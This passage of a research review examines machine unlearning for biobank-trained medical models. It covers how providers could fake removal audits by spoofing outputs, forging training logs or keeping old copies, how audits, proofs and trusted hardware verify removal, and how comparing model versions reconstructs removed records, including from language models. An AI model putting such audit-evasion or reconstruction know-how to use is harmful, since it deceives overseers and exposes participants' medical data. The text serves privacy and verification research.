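Removed information could return even without an attacker. A provider that updates its model every year by training it further on the remaining participants' data would be doing much the same thing as Siddiqui and colleagues did. A hospital could also restore information by accident when it compresses the model to run on its own computers. An unlearned model that passed an audit might therefore fail the same audit later, so the auditor should test it again after every update and test every compressed version that people will use.

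## Can an outsider check the removal if the provider might cheat?

Most of the tests so far assume that the provider supplies the right model and doesn't tamper with its outputs. But a provider might cheat to avoid the cost of retraining, or to keep any accuracy the model gained from the withdrawn data. If the participant suspects that the provider only claimed to remove her records, what she or an auditor can establish depends on whether they have access to the model's outputs, activations, parameters, or training records.

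### Faked answers

An auditor with black-box access sends the model a scan and gets back a list of probabilities. The provider controls this reply, which doesn't have to come from the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two methods for faking it.

The first deals with requests to remove particular records. The provider keeps the original model and a list of the records it was supposed to remove. When a query matches a record on the list, the provider's software returns the model's probabilities for someone else with the same diagnosis, whose data the model never trained on. All other queries get the model's real answer. Setup takes one pass of unused records through the model, and each later query needs only a quick lookup.

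The second deals with requests to remove a whole class, such as every photograph of one person. The provider retrains only the final layer, so that the model's predictions for that class become uncertain. The earlier layers, which hold most of what the model learned, remain unchanged.

Zhou and colleagues tested these fakes on three image collections against three output-based checks: accuracy on the removed data, the membership test LiRA, and *TAPE* (2025), which compares a model before and after the removal. The fakes passed 97.0% of the time for removing classes and 97.7% for removing individual records. No check caught more than 6% of them on any collection.

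A cleverer statistic would not solve the problem, because every output-based check works from the same replies. If the faked replies have the same distribution as an honestly unlearned model's, no calculation can separate the two. Small imperfections in the fakes do add up, however. If the distributions of faked and honest replies differ by at most ε on each query, then after T queries an auditor's advantage is at most

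1 − (1 − ε)^T

where 0 means guessing and 1 means always telling them apart. With ε = 0.01 and 50 queries, the limit is about 0.39. A patient auditor might therefore expose a careless fake, but not a perfect one.

An auditor could try to get past the lookup by cropping or brightening the participant's scan, since the software recognises only exact copies, but the provider could then start matching near-copies too. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) instead hides the auditor's queries using private information retrieval, which lets an auditor look up a database entry without revealing which one. The provider has to commit to the database first, so it can't change the entries later. This should help when the provider can't predict what the auditor will ask. After a withdrawal, though, the provider knows whose records matter and could fake those entries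 before committing.

### Evidence that the provider computes

A provider might also offer its own evidence. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose a score for language models, calculated by the provider, that measures how much less likely the unlearned model is than the original to produce a given answer. They call the removal auditable if the score clearly separates the forget set from the retain set.

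They tested eleven unlearning methods for auditability, forgetting, general usefulness and resistance to attacks that reveal what the provider removed. No method did well on all four. Some left no clear difference between the two sets for the provider to show, while others left a difference that outsiders could also detect.

Their remedy has two stages. If a method's score is too weak, the provider trains the unlearned model further to widen the gap. The target is an average gap of 6 on a natural-log scale, which makes each piece of a removed answer about 400 times less likely than before, on average. The provider then puts the original model back into service to draft replies, and a filter rejects any draft to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability than the original does.

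Tiwary and colleagues found that this arrangement matched the retrained model on auditability and resistance to attacks. But it only suppresses the participant's data, which remains in the parameters of the model that writes the replies. The evidence of deletion comes from a second model that only helps to filter those replies. A participant who saw a good score would have no reason to suspect that the first model still held their data.

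### Checking the activations

Faked outputs leave the model's internal processing almost unchanged, so Zhou and colleagues propose checking that instead. Their audit works as follows:

1. The auditor runs the original and unlearned models on the removed records and on an equal number of retained ones. For individual removals, the retained records come from the same classes.
2. For each record, the auditor measures four kinds of change in the activations: which units respond most strongly, the direction of the whole list of activations, which other records have the most similar activations, and how typical the record looks among others with its label.
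3. The auditor subtracts the average change for the retained records from the average change for the removed ones. This separates the effect of the removal from changes that affect the whole model.
4. The auditor shuffles the labels "removed" and "retained" many times to see what differences arise by chance. The provider passes only if at least two of the four measures exceed a threshold set by these shuffles.

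The audit accepted 98.9% of genuine class removals and rejected 99.5% of fake ones. For individual records, it accepted 94.9% of genuine removals and rejected 99.8% of fake ones. At these rates, about 1 in 20 honest providers would fail an audit of individual records.

A provider who removes only some of the data is harder to catch. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhou and colleagues retrained models without some of the records they were supposed to remove. The audit accepted the result 3.7% of the time when they left out a quarter of those records and 64.7% of the time when they left out three quarters, even though the model had still trained on the remaining quarter.

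Passing the audit also doesn't show that the removal worked. Selective synaptic dampening passed in about 94% of record removals, although a simplified version of it failed Ribero's comparison with a retrained model. A pass is better evidence that the provider targeted the right records than that their influence is gone.

The audit needs considerable cooperation, since the provider has to supply both models and the auditor needs the removed records and a sample of the retained ones. The auditor can run the models without seeing their parameters, but the software must report the activations accurately. Zhou and colleagues assume that it does, and they leave open whether the submitted model is the one in use. A provider could pass by properly unlearning one copy for the auditor while customers continue to use the original.

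The main record tests also removed 10% of the training data at once, or about 5,000 photographs if the models trained on all of CIFAR-10's training set. Random variation in an average over the removed records shrinks with the square root of the number of records. With one participant's twelve scans, it would be about 20 times as large, so a faint effect would be easy to miss.

### Markers planted before training

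Data owners can prepare for an audit by planting a marker in some of their records before training, a method Sommer and colleagues proposed in 2022. A marker might be a small white square in the corner of a scan, paired with a label that the owner chooses. A model that trains on enough of these scans learns to give that label whenever the square appears. After the owner withdraws the marked scans, an auditor puts the square on new scans and checks whether the model still gives the chosen label.

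Suppose a model without the marker would give that label to 10% of the test scans by chance. The auditor tries ten scans and decides in advance that five or more hits will count as evidence of cheating. The probability of this happening by chance is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10

which is about 0.16%. An honest provider would therefore fail about one audit in 600.

The chance of catching a cheating provider depends on how well the model learned the marker. If a model that still holds the marker gives the chosen label 80% of the time, the auditor will see fewer than five hits, and so miss the cheating, in only 0.6% of audits. At 50%, the auditor will miss it in 38% of audits. The auditor should therefore test the marker before the provider removes anything, because if the model never learned it, a provider who did nothing would still pass.

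Markers can't help with models that already exist, because they have to be in the data before training. One participant's dozen scans may also be too few for a large model to learn her marker. A biobank could mark many people's records, but that would mean deliberately adding false labels to medical data. Anyone who discovered the marker could then use it to make the model give a wrong diagnosis.

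A dishonest provider can also get around markers. A provider who recognises the white square could remove its effect from the model but keep what the model learned from the rest of the participant's data. It could also fake the replies to marked scans, since the auditor sees only outputs. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* that marker methods offer no theoretical guarantee of when they work.

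A later variant, model seeding, is meant to link the planted signal to a person's genuine records, so that the signal's disappearance would also be evidence about those records. Wang and colleagues published a version in 2026. Model seeding should reduce the risk that a provider removes only the marker, but it requires preparation during training. Zhou and colleagues group it with markers as a method that depends on signals arranged in advance.

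### Why parameters prove so little

An auditor with access to the parameters could run the model independently, so the provider could no longer fake the model's replies. But the auditor couldn't prove from the parameters that the provider had left out the participant's data. Thudi and colleagues show that training with or without a record can produce the same parameters.

In the blood-pressure example, suppose each training step takes two readings and moves the parameter halfway towards their mean. If the participant's reading is 190 and the other is 120, the mean is 155. Readings of 150 and 160 have the same mean, so they would move the parameter by the same amount. Someone who saw only the resulting parameter could not tell which pair the provider had used.

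An auditor might ask for a training log that lists the batch of records used at each step and includes copies of the parameters saved along the way. The auditor can then repeat a step and check that it produces the next set of parameters. The auditor has to allow a small error because different computers round numbers slightly differently.

Thudi and colleagues exploit that allowance. The provider replaces each logged batch that contains the unwanted record with one that has nearly the same effect. To find a replacement, the provider tries many random batches of other records and keeps the closest match. The model doesn't change, but the log now describes training without that record.

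In experiments with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, individual steps were forged with an error of about one in a million, using batches of 1,000 images. The error stayed below one in ten thousand even when the replacements came from only 1,000 images. Larger batches made forging much easier because each record contributes less to the average.

Forging can also take little computation compared with retraining. The provider has to replace every step that used the participant's data. If she has twelve scans, each used ten times in separate batches, and the provider tries 100 replacements each time, this takes 12 × 10 × 100 = 12,000 trial steps. Stibbe and colleagues needed 734,000 steps to train their hospital-record model.

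These were early experiments, and Thudi and colleagues accept that a stricter check might catch their forgeries. They expect forgers and checkers to keep improving their methods in response to each other. An unusual patient's scan may also be harder to replace, especially in a small batch, because there may be no combination of other people's scans that has the same effect.

They conclude that unlearning should not be defined by how close a model's parameters are to a retrained model's. If closeness were enough, a provider with a suitable forgery could claim success without doing anything. The (ε, δ) definition avoids this problem because it compares procedures rather than single models, but an auditor then needs evidence that the provider ran the promised procedure.

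*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that a provider can use against both behavioural tests and training logs. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) summarises them. The provider uses the participant's removed records to choose batches of retained records that imitate their effect on training. It trains the model on those batches, then presents a log as evidence of unlearning. The log need not mention the participant, yet the model keeps much of what it learned from her data.

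### Proving every step

Eisenhofer and colleagues replace the log with cryptographic proofs. They use hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Finding two different files with the same hash is practically impossible, so a provider that publishes a dataset's hash can't later pretend to have used another dataset. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The provider and the participants agree on procedures for training and unlearning. The provider then publishes hashes of the starting model and an empty dataset.
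2. The provider trains the model, publishes new hashes, and proves that the new model came from running the agreed procedure on the committed data.
3. When someone withdraws, the provider runs the agreed unlearning procedure and proves that it did so correctly. It also proves that her records are no longer in the committed dataset.
4. The provider adds the hashes of her records to a permanent list of removals. Every later proof must show that the training data contains nothing on this list, so the provider can't quietly put her records back the following year.

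The proofs in steps 2 and 3 are SNARKs, which let one party show that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its private inputs, so the checker doesn't need to see the training data or the model.

The list of removals is a hash chain. The provider hashes each new entry together with the hash of all the earlier ones, so deleting an old entry would change the final hash. The participant receives a short proof that her record is on the list. Together with the proof that the list and the training data share no records, this shows that her record is not in the training data.

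The protocol has to start with training because a correct unlearning step means little if nobody knows what the original model trained on. Starting there also makes the forgeries that Thudi and colleagues describe much harder. The agreed procedure fixes the random choices in advance with a seed, a number from which the computer generates them, so the provider can't pick convenient replacement batches afterwards.

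### What the proofs cost

Proving a computation takes far longer than running it. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on a server with two processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. They trained each model on 100 artificial records of ten numbers each, going through the data three times:

| Model | Time to create the training proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
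| Logistic regression | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network with 2 hidden units | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network with 4 hidden units | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The largest of these networks has about 50 parameters, roughly a millionth as many as Stibbe and colleagues' hospital-record model. The time also grew in proportion to the amount of data. For linear regression, the largest dataset contained 3,324 numbers and took 13 minutes 36 seconds. At the same rate, ten numbers for each of 500,000 biobank participants would take about two weeks. A brain scan contains far more than ten numbers, so a proof for a network trained on the biobank's scans is far from practical with this system.

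Proving the removal of ten records from the linear model took about five minutes with retraining and 53 seconds with a form of gradient ascent. A third method, which subtracts the updates the provider saved for those records during training, took 2 minutes 18 seconds. Proving that a particular record was absent took less than a second.

The proof shows only that the provider followed the agreed procedure. This is a serious problem for the methods that use less computation, because the procedure itself can be wrong. In the earlier blood-pressure example, subtracting recorded updates gave 87.5 instead of the correct 110, yet the provider could still prove that it had followed that procedure. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the parties must choose a suitable procedure beforehand, much as web browsers and servers must agree on a secure form of encryption.

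A biobank may be able to avoid some of this work. When an organisation collects data once and later only removes people from it, as in many biomedical studies, the provider needs to prove the training only once. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that proving the unlearning might be enough if participants trust the original training. An auditor could also check the proofs on behalf of all 500,000 participants.

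### Trusted hardware and trusted authorities

A provider could instead run the training and unlearning in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor designed to resist tampering by the computer's owner. The hardware produces a signed statement of what it ran, and the participant or auditor checks the signature. Weng and colleagues designed a protocol of this kind for SISA, the method that divides the training data into shards.

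Trusted hardware should be much faster than a SNARK, since the processor trains the model normally instead of building a mathematical proof of every operation, so it is the more realistic choice for a large medical model. But everyone has to trust the manufacturer, whereas the proofs of Eisenhofer and colleagues depend only on cryptographic assumptions. Attackers have also found ways to extract secrets from such hardware by watching side effects like timing. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention its limited memory and the difficulty of using graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large networks.

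*TrustErase* (2026) relies on a trusted verification authority, which trains the original model and holds secret keys for its different parts. When a user asks for information to be unlearned, the provider supplies a modified model and the authority checks its structure and behaviour. The scheme is simple to understand, but the authority has to be willing and able to train the original model.

UK Biobank could play a smaller version of this role for models trained on its own research platform. The platform could record which files each training job read and store a hash of the resulting model. The provider could not alter this record afterwards, and nobody would need to produce a SNARK. The record would not cover models that researchers trained elsewhere on downloaded data.

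### The copy nobody mentions

None of these methods can show that a provider hasn't kept a copy of the original model. An employee could save the model to another disk before unlearning begins. The provider could then produce a valid proof about the official copy while continuing to use the saved one.

Verifiable inference solves part of this problem. The provider attaches a proof to each prediction, showing that it came from the model whose hash the provider published. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend adding this to their protocol. A hospital that insisted on such proofs could be sure it was using the unlearned model, but other customers might still receive predictions from the old one.

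The same is true of the participant's data. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat secure erasure as a separate, difficult problem. Their proof of absence also covers only exact records. If the provider changes one pixel of a scan and files it under another participant's code, the scan has a new hash and no longer matches the list of removals. To prevent this, the biobank could publish hashes of the records it supplied and require providers to prove that their training data contained nothing else.

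Proofs can't rule out hidden copies, so contracts, inspections and penalties are needed for those. A proof still makes cheating riskier, because a provider who published one and secretly kept using the old model would have made a specific false statement. An investigator who later found the old model in use could check it against the published hashes.

### When neither side trusts the other

An auditor may be untrustworthy too. Tang and colleagues consider a provider who might do only part of the promised unlearning, and an auditor who can only query the model and follows the rules but is curious about the people whose data remains (the retain set). They prove that, for convex models, an audit good enough to catch the provider must also reveal something about who is in that set.

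Their result connects three quantities. The chance of passing a provider who did only part of the work is α, and the chance of failing an honest one is α′. The third, β, is the auditor's advantage in guessing whether a particular person's record is in the retain set, where 0 is no better than random and 1 is always right. Apart from correction terms that shrink as the dataset grows,

β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′)

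The number κ measures how closely the two questions are linked:

κ = (|ρ| / (1 − η)) · (‖g‖ / ‖G‖)

Here η is the fraction of the unlearning that the provider carried out. The lengths ‖g‖ and ‖G‖ measure how strongly the retained record and the whole forget set, respectively, influence the model's parameters. The value ρ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the directions of those influences align.

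Removing any record slightly changes the model's replies. To detect incomplete unlearning, the auditor needs queries whose replies depend on the forget set. A retained record that affects the parameters in a similar way also affects those replies, so they contain information about that record too.

In one of the experiments, κ was 2.96 when the provider had done 90% of the unlearning. For the same records, the formula gives 0.296 for a provider that had done none. If the auditor wants both error rates to be 5%, catching the provider that did none would give the auditor an advantage of at least 0.296 × 0.9, or about 0.27, in guessing whether one particular person was in the data. Catching the provider that did 90% would give an advantage of at least 0.9, because detecting such a small shortfall takes much more sensitive queries.

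Most retained records had little in common with the forget set, so κ was close to zero for them. A few were much more exposed. In the biobank, these might be people with the same rare disease as the participant who left. κ was also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the forget set's size, so removing one record at a time would make it about ten times as large as removing 100 together. This is a reason to audit withdrawals in batches.

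Adding noise to the replies protects the retained people only by making the audit less accurate, and the auditor can cancel out the noise by sending more queries. The auditor also can't choose queries that reveal nothing about these people without first knowing who they are.

The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but Tang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested some. They trained 128 networks on shopping records and 32 on photographs, then unlearned 1,000 of the shopping records and 500 of the photographs. As the auditor made more queries, the audit became more accurate and the auditor learned more about whose data remained. Ten random queries were enough to expose a provider who had done only 10% of the unlearning.

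Cryptographic proofs largely avoid this conflict because the auditor checks a proof and never queries the model. Tang and colleagues are still cautious because Zhang and colleagues showed that providers can forge some proofs of unlearning. That objection is strong against ordinary training logs but weaker against a protocol like the one by Eisenhofer and colleagues, where the provider commits to the data and random choices in advance. Tang and colleagues recommend combining such proofs with differential privacy in both training and unlearning. They consider designing an audit that catches cheating, resists forgery and protects everyone else an unsolved problem.

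The conflict is smaller if the biobank does the audit itself. It already holds the records of everyone in the retain set and knows which projects received them, so it would learn little from the model's replies. It could therefore query the model much more thoroughly than a hired outsider should. The participant would have to trust the biobank to report the results honestly, even if they embarrassed researchers it had approved.

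## Can removal or its verification expose the person who withdrew?

Removing a participant's data creates a second version of the model. The two versions differ because of her data, so anyone who has both can compare them to learn about her.

In the blood-pressure example, the mean was 140 with five people and 127.5 after the fifth left. Someone who saw both means and knew how many people each covered could compute the fifth person's reading as 5 × 140 − 4 × 127.5 = 190, which can't be worked out from either mean alone.

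That removal was exact, so it satisfied (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε and δ both equal to zero. The definition limits only what someone can learn from the new model alone, so it doesn't protect against someone who also kept the old one.

### Detecting that someone left

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds a membership test on this comparison. The attacker has a person's record and can query the model before and after the removal, but can't see its parameters. The attacker trains shadow models on similar data, retrains them with one record left out, and notes how the predicted probabilities for that record change. A classifier trained on these changes separates removed records from records that were never in the data.

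The table gives the chance that a test ranks a removed record above one the model never trained on, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The provider retrained from scratch each time.

| Model and data | Ordinary test on the old version | Test on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census incomes | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Instagram data | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Large image network, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
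| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |

In the first two rows, the ordinary test revealed nothing when run on the original model, and the removal itself exposed the person. The last row shows that this doesn't always happen. The figures are averages, so they don't show the risk to any one person.

The risk of exposure also depends on the method of removal. Chen and colleagues found their attack weaker against SISA, which splits the data among several networks, because each record then has less effect on the combined answer. But SISA is not a dependable defence. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) used a model's versions from before and after removal to sort photographs into removed, retained and never seen. They sorted 95.6% correctly in a test of SISA on one collection.

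An attacker who succeeds learns that the participant's record was in the training data and that she later withdrew. If everyone in that data had the same disease, the attacker also learns her diagnosis.

### Reconstructing the record

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered the removed record itself, without having it beforehand. Their attacker has the parameters of both versions and some public data from the same population. For linear regression, the parameters before the removal (β⁺) and after it (β⁻) satisfy

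C(β⁺ − β⁻) = αx

Here x is the list of the removed person's features and α is a single unknown number. C is a matrix describing how the features vary together in the training data, and the attacker can estimate it from the public data. Multiplying C by the change in parameters gives a multiple of x. Most such models include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so the attacker divides the result by its entry for that feature to correct the scale.

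Suppose the model predicts blood pressure from age, and the multiplication gives 3,100 for age and 50 for the constant. Dividing 3,100 by 50 gives the age of the person who left, 62. If the attacker knows C exactly, 50 is also how far her blood pressure was above the new model's prediction for her, so a prediction of 140 would mean her reading was 190.

Bertran and colleagues removed people one at a time from models of American incomes, fully retraining each time, and reconstructed the removed records almost perfectly. But LiRA, the likelihood-ratio membership test, did little better than guessing on linear models of the same survey data, so an auditor who ran only that test would have considered these models safe.

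The attack also works when the provider trains only a final layer on top of a fixed transformation, and it produced recognisable copies of removed photographs. This is worrying for a provider that fits only a final layer to participants' scans. The noise in Guo and colleagues' certified removals does not protect against the attack, because the provider draws it only once, before training, so it cancels out when one version of the model is subtracted from the other.

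Retraining a whole neural network from a new random start makes this attack harder because it changes every parameter for reasons unrelated to the participant. Approximate methods start from the old parameters, so more of the change comes from the removal.

### Recovering text from language models

Retraining does not fully protect text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models with and without certain documents, then used both versions to reconstruct the missing ones. Their attack scores each possible next word by

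log q = log p_new + w · (log p_old − log p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the word's probabilities under the two versions, and a w above 1 exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose w is 2 and the removal cut the probability of "stroke" from 0.20 to 0.05 but left "migraine" at 0.30. The old model alone would choose "migraine". The combined score is proportional to p_old² / p_new, which is 0.8 for "stroke" and 0.3 for "migraine", so the attacker chooses "stroke".

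Wu and colleagues tested this on artificial patient notes, with an attacker who knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth. The attacker never recovered the rest of a note exactly from the model after removal alone, but did so for 14% of notes from the model before removal and for 21% using both. Most of the risk therefore came from the old model, but the removal increased it by half.

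*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs no such details. A language model has a separate list of numbers for each word, or piece of a word, in its vocabulary. Removing a text by gradient ascent changes the lists for its words, so comparing the model before and after removal shows which words the text contained. The attack then assembles these words into sentences and keeps those that are much more probable under the old version than the new one.

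When a 7-billion-parameter model had unlearned eight question-and-answer records about TOFU's invented authors, the attack reproduced 95% of those records exactly. Retraining from scratch made the attack far less successful, but it still recovered a few records.

Both experiments used models that had partly memorised the small datasets they were fine-tuned on. In one test of *TRACE* on a smaller model, the share of texts recovered exactly rose from 51% after four passes through the training data to 84% after six. An attacker would probably recover less from a model trained on data from 500,000 people.

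### Noise and less detailed answers

Chen and colleagues tested several defences against their membership attack. These are the results for one version of the attack on logistic regression with the Instagram data:

| Defence | Attack score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Show only the highest probability | 0.947 |
| Make all probabilities less extreme | 0.635 |
| Show only the predicted label | 0.546 |
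| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.519 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 | 0.477 |

Showing only labels takes no effort to set up, but it would make many medical models much less useful. A doctor needs to know whether a patient's risk of stroke is 2% or 40%, and the label "no stroke" covers both. Chen and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to estimate the hidden probabilities by sending many queries.

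Differential privacy has a better theoretical basis. If the original model was trained with a small ε for each person, it reveals little about the participant. A new model trained without her data, using fresh noise, adds nothing from her record, so the guarantee still protects her against someone who has both models.

For a simple average over a biobank, this protection barely reduces accuracy. Removing a reading of 190 from 500,000 readings would lower a mean of 127.5 by about 0.000125. An attacker would have to multiply that change by 500,000 to recover her reading, which would also multiply any noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00014 to each published mean would leave the attacker's estimate uncertain by about 100 points.

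Neural networks need noise at every training step, which hurts their performance much more. In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) used differential privacy to make a different two-version attack roughly as accurate as guessing, but the models' accuracy on new photographs dropped by 33% to 43%. Wu and colleagues also found that adding enough noise to remove most of their attack's advantage left the language model barely better than before fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues got the best balance between privacy and performance from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training but offers no privacy guarantee.

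### Removing people in batches

If the people with readings of 190 and 135 leave together, the mean of the other three is 125. Comparing this with the earlier mean gives only the sum of the two missing readings, 325. A stranger can't work out either reading from that sum, but anyone who knows the 135 can still work out the 190.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing ten of 5,000 records together lowered the attack's score from 0.972 to 0.842. Removing records in batches helped less against *TRACE*, which still exactly reproduced 71% of the records when the provider removed 128 at once.

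Batches also save computation, but the participant's data stays in the working model until enough other people have left.

### Withholding the old version

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can switch off and destroy the old version. This prevents new comparisons between the old and new versions, although an attacker may have already saved some of the old one's answers. Destroying the old version also conflicts with auditing. The activation audit by Zhou and colleagues requires both versions, and *TRACE* notes that companies often keep old versions for auditing or in case an update fails. The method that Sarmasarkar and colleagues use needs only the unlearned model, which is safer for the participant.

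Once a provider has published a model's parameters, it can't withhold the old version, because anyone who downloaded the file can keep it. Wu and colleagues point out that users often save earlier versions for their own fine-tuning. UK Biobank would have a smaller form of this problem if it had passed a model's parameters to other research groups. It could require them to delete the file, but would have to take their word that they had done so.

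The provider could prevent the comparison by keeping the new version private, but everyone else would go on using the model that contains the participant's data. A better choice for a neural network is to retrain from a new random start, with many withdrawals and some new participants in the same update. Chen and colleagues found that adding new records does little by itself to hide a removal, so most of the protection would have to come from the new start and the number of withdrawals handled together.

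### Risks to the people who stay

A participant who compares the model's versions from before and after removal to check that her own data is gone can also learn about other people. Removing data tends to change a model's predictions more for photographs it never saw than for those it still trains on, so stable predictions suggest that a photograph is still in the training data. On CIFAR-10, an attack by Xue and colleagues that compared the two versions was right 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 82% to 86% using either version alone.

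Their attacker had 5% of the training data removed, the equivalent of 25,000 people in the biobank. When Chen and colleagues removed a single record, their attack on the remaining records scored below 0.6. So one participant's withdrawal probably adds little risk for the others.

Fu and colleagues report that a standard membership test flagged 80% of retained CIFAR-10 photographs before a removal and 91% after it. The comparison doesn't include the share of unseen photographs that the test flagged, so the rise could have occurred because the test flagged more photographs overall, whether or not the model had trained on them.

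### Testing for a record after destroying it

UK Biobank promises to destroy everything a participant provided if she chooses "no further use". After that, an auditor can't run a membership or relearning test for her, because both need her records.

Many unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, also need the record. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that organisations often process requests in batches, so they may keep a withdrawn record for months, during which someone could steal it. Retraining avoids the problem because the provider only has to leave the record out.

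Newatia and colleagues offer a faster method that also lets the provider delete the record immediately. At the end of training, the provider saves the total gradient over all the records. After deleting the participant's record, it computes the total for everyone else and subtracts:

gradient of the removed data = saved total − total for the retain set

The provider uses the result to take one gradient ascent step, resets the parameters most closely tied to the removed data, and trains on the retain set. The method has no proof, and its main privacy check was a population-wide membership attack, which can overstate how well unlearning works.

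The provider may also be able to recover the deleted record. In the blood-pressure model, the gradients at the mean of 140 add up to 0, and those of the four people who stay add up to 100, so the missing gradient is −100. That gradient equals 2 × (140 − reading), which means the deleted reading was 190. Newatia and colleagues argue that recovering records from a saved total is difficult in practice. This is probably true for large networks and large forget sets, but for one person and a simple model, deleting the record protects the person much less than it seems to.

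### Who could keep the record?

The biobank could remove the participant from researchers' projects immediately, lock away one copy of her record for the auditor, and delete it when the audit ended. This is workable, but a strong membership test would make heavy use of her data. U-LiRA trains half of its shadow models on the record in question, so an audit with 256 shadow models would train 128 of them on a scan that she had asked nobody to use again. The biobank should ask her permission first, and the auditor should destroy those models as well. Once the copy was deleted, nobody could repeat the test when the provider next updated its model.

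Alternatively, the participant could keep a copy of her scan and test the model whenever she liked. If the provider has published the parameters, she can do this privately on her own computer. Otherwise, she has to send the scan to the same provider she asked to stop using it, which could recognise it and fake the result. She would also need the scan in exactly the form the model was trained on, and few people could train the shadow models that a good test requires.

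The biobank could also destroy the record and keep only a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash. The commitment can help prove that the provider left the record out of the training data, but it can't replace the scan in a membership or relearning test, because nobody can recover the scan from it.

Short records also need extra protection. There are only about 200 plausible whole-number blood pressures, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. The biobank should combine the record with a long random number before hashing it, and give that number only to the participant.

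A trusted third party could hold an encrypted copy of the participant's record for a fixed period and test the model after each update. This allows the most thorough checking, but it creates another copy that someone could steal, and the record would still exist after the biobank had promised to destroy it. If the participant held the decryption key, nobody could run a test without her, but she would still have to trust the third party not to keep an unencrypted copy.

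For most participants, it would be better to test the provider's method on other people's records, as Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit does, because the biobank then doesn't have to keep anything from the person who left. But such a test could miss a strong trace of someone with a rare disease, so participants with rare diseases have the best reason to ask for a test before the biobank destroys their records.

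### What biobanks already keep

Biobanks already keep some information about people who leave. LifeGene, for example, does so to avoid contacting them again and to study why people withdraw. Melham and colleagues also quote a template from P3G, a Canadian organisation that helps biobanks standardise their documents. Under one of the template's options, the biobank keeps only the signed consent form and the withdrawal, as a record of the person's wishes.

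A biobank could add a commitment to this small file without keeping any medical data. It would also have to decide what to do with the code that links the participant to her records. Another option in the P3G template is to delete that code, so that the biobank can collect nothing more about her. If the biobank deletes the code before providers have finished their removals, nobody can check whether they removed the right person's data. The biobank should keep the code until the last provider has reported back, and tell the participant when she withdraws that it will do this.

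## What guarantee could each level of withdrawal carry?

UK Biobank's three levels of withdrawal apply to letters, health records, and stored data and samples. They don't mention trained models, so a participant who picks a level can't tell what will happen to a model that has already learned from her data. A biobank could attach a promise about models to each level if somebody can check whether the model's provider keeps it.

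### Matching promises to levels

Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, come close to proposing such a scheme. They compare four ways of removing a patient's data from a medical model by how much assurance each gives. Retraining from scratch gives the most assurance in practice. They warn that approximate methods may not be good enough when a patient has withdrawn consent. If they aren't, the provider may have to retrain the model, use a method with a proved bound, or retire the model.

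Their comparison doesn't cover which of these a participant would get at each level of withdrawal. The table matches them to levels using existing practice and published proposals, or inference where neither gives an answer.

| Level and promise | What the participant is told | Evidence the provider keeps | Who can check | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Models can keep learning from your data, including new health records | None about models | No check needed | Nothing done to a model |
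| No further access | Models can keep learning from what we already hold, but not from anything we receive later | List of training records, with the date the biobank received each one | The biobank | A training record that arrived after the withdrawal |
| No further use: exclusion | No new model will train on your data | List of training records for every model | The biobank, or an auditor who has her code | Her code on a later list, or training data missing from the list |
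| No further use: retirement or retraining | We will switch off or retrain the models we control by a stated date | Register of models, training logs, file hashes | The biobank on its own platform; elsewhere, an inspector | An old version still in use after the date |
| No further use: removal with a stated ε | Tests can tell our model from a retrained one only slightly better than guessing | The proof, its settings and a running total of removals | A specialist auditor | A proof that doesn't fit the model, or more removals than it allows |
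| No further use: suppression | The model still holds what it learned from you, but we block some answers | Filter settings and test results | Anyone who can query the model | An answer that gets past the filter, or a copy without the filter |

### The levels that leave old models alone

Choosing "no further contact" does not change any model. Under UK Biobank's current wording, even a participant's future health records could be used to train future models. Someone who chose this level because AI made her uneasy might think she had left the study. A sentence on the form explaining this would prevent the misunderstanding.

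Under "no further access", researchers can keep their existing models and train new ones on data the biobank already had when the participant withdrew. This is an inference from UK Biobank's rule, which is about collecting data. The provider would need to know when the biobank received each record. If a participant withdraws in May and a hospital sends her March diagnosis in July, the biobank should not have obtained that diagnosis, even though it predates her withdrawal.

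Her record then stops, which can mislead a model. Suppose she withdraws in 2026 and has a stroke in 2028. A provider that trains a model in 2030 and treats the lack of a diagnosis as good health will count her as someone who never had a stroke. Medical statisticians would usually count her as stroke-free only up to 2026 and as unknown after that.

### Keeping her out of future training

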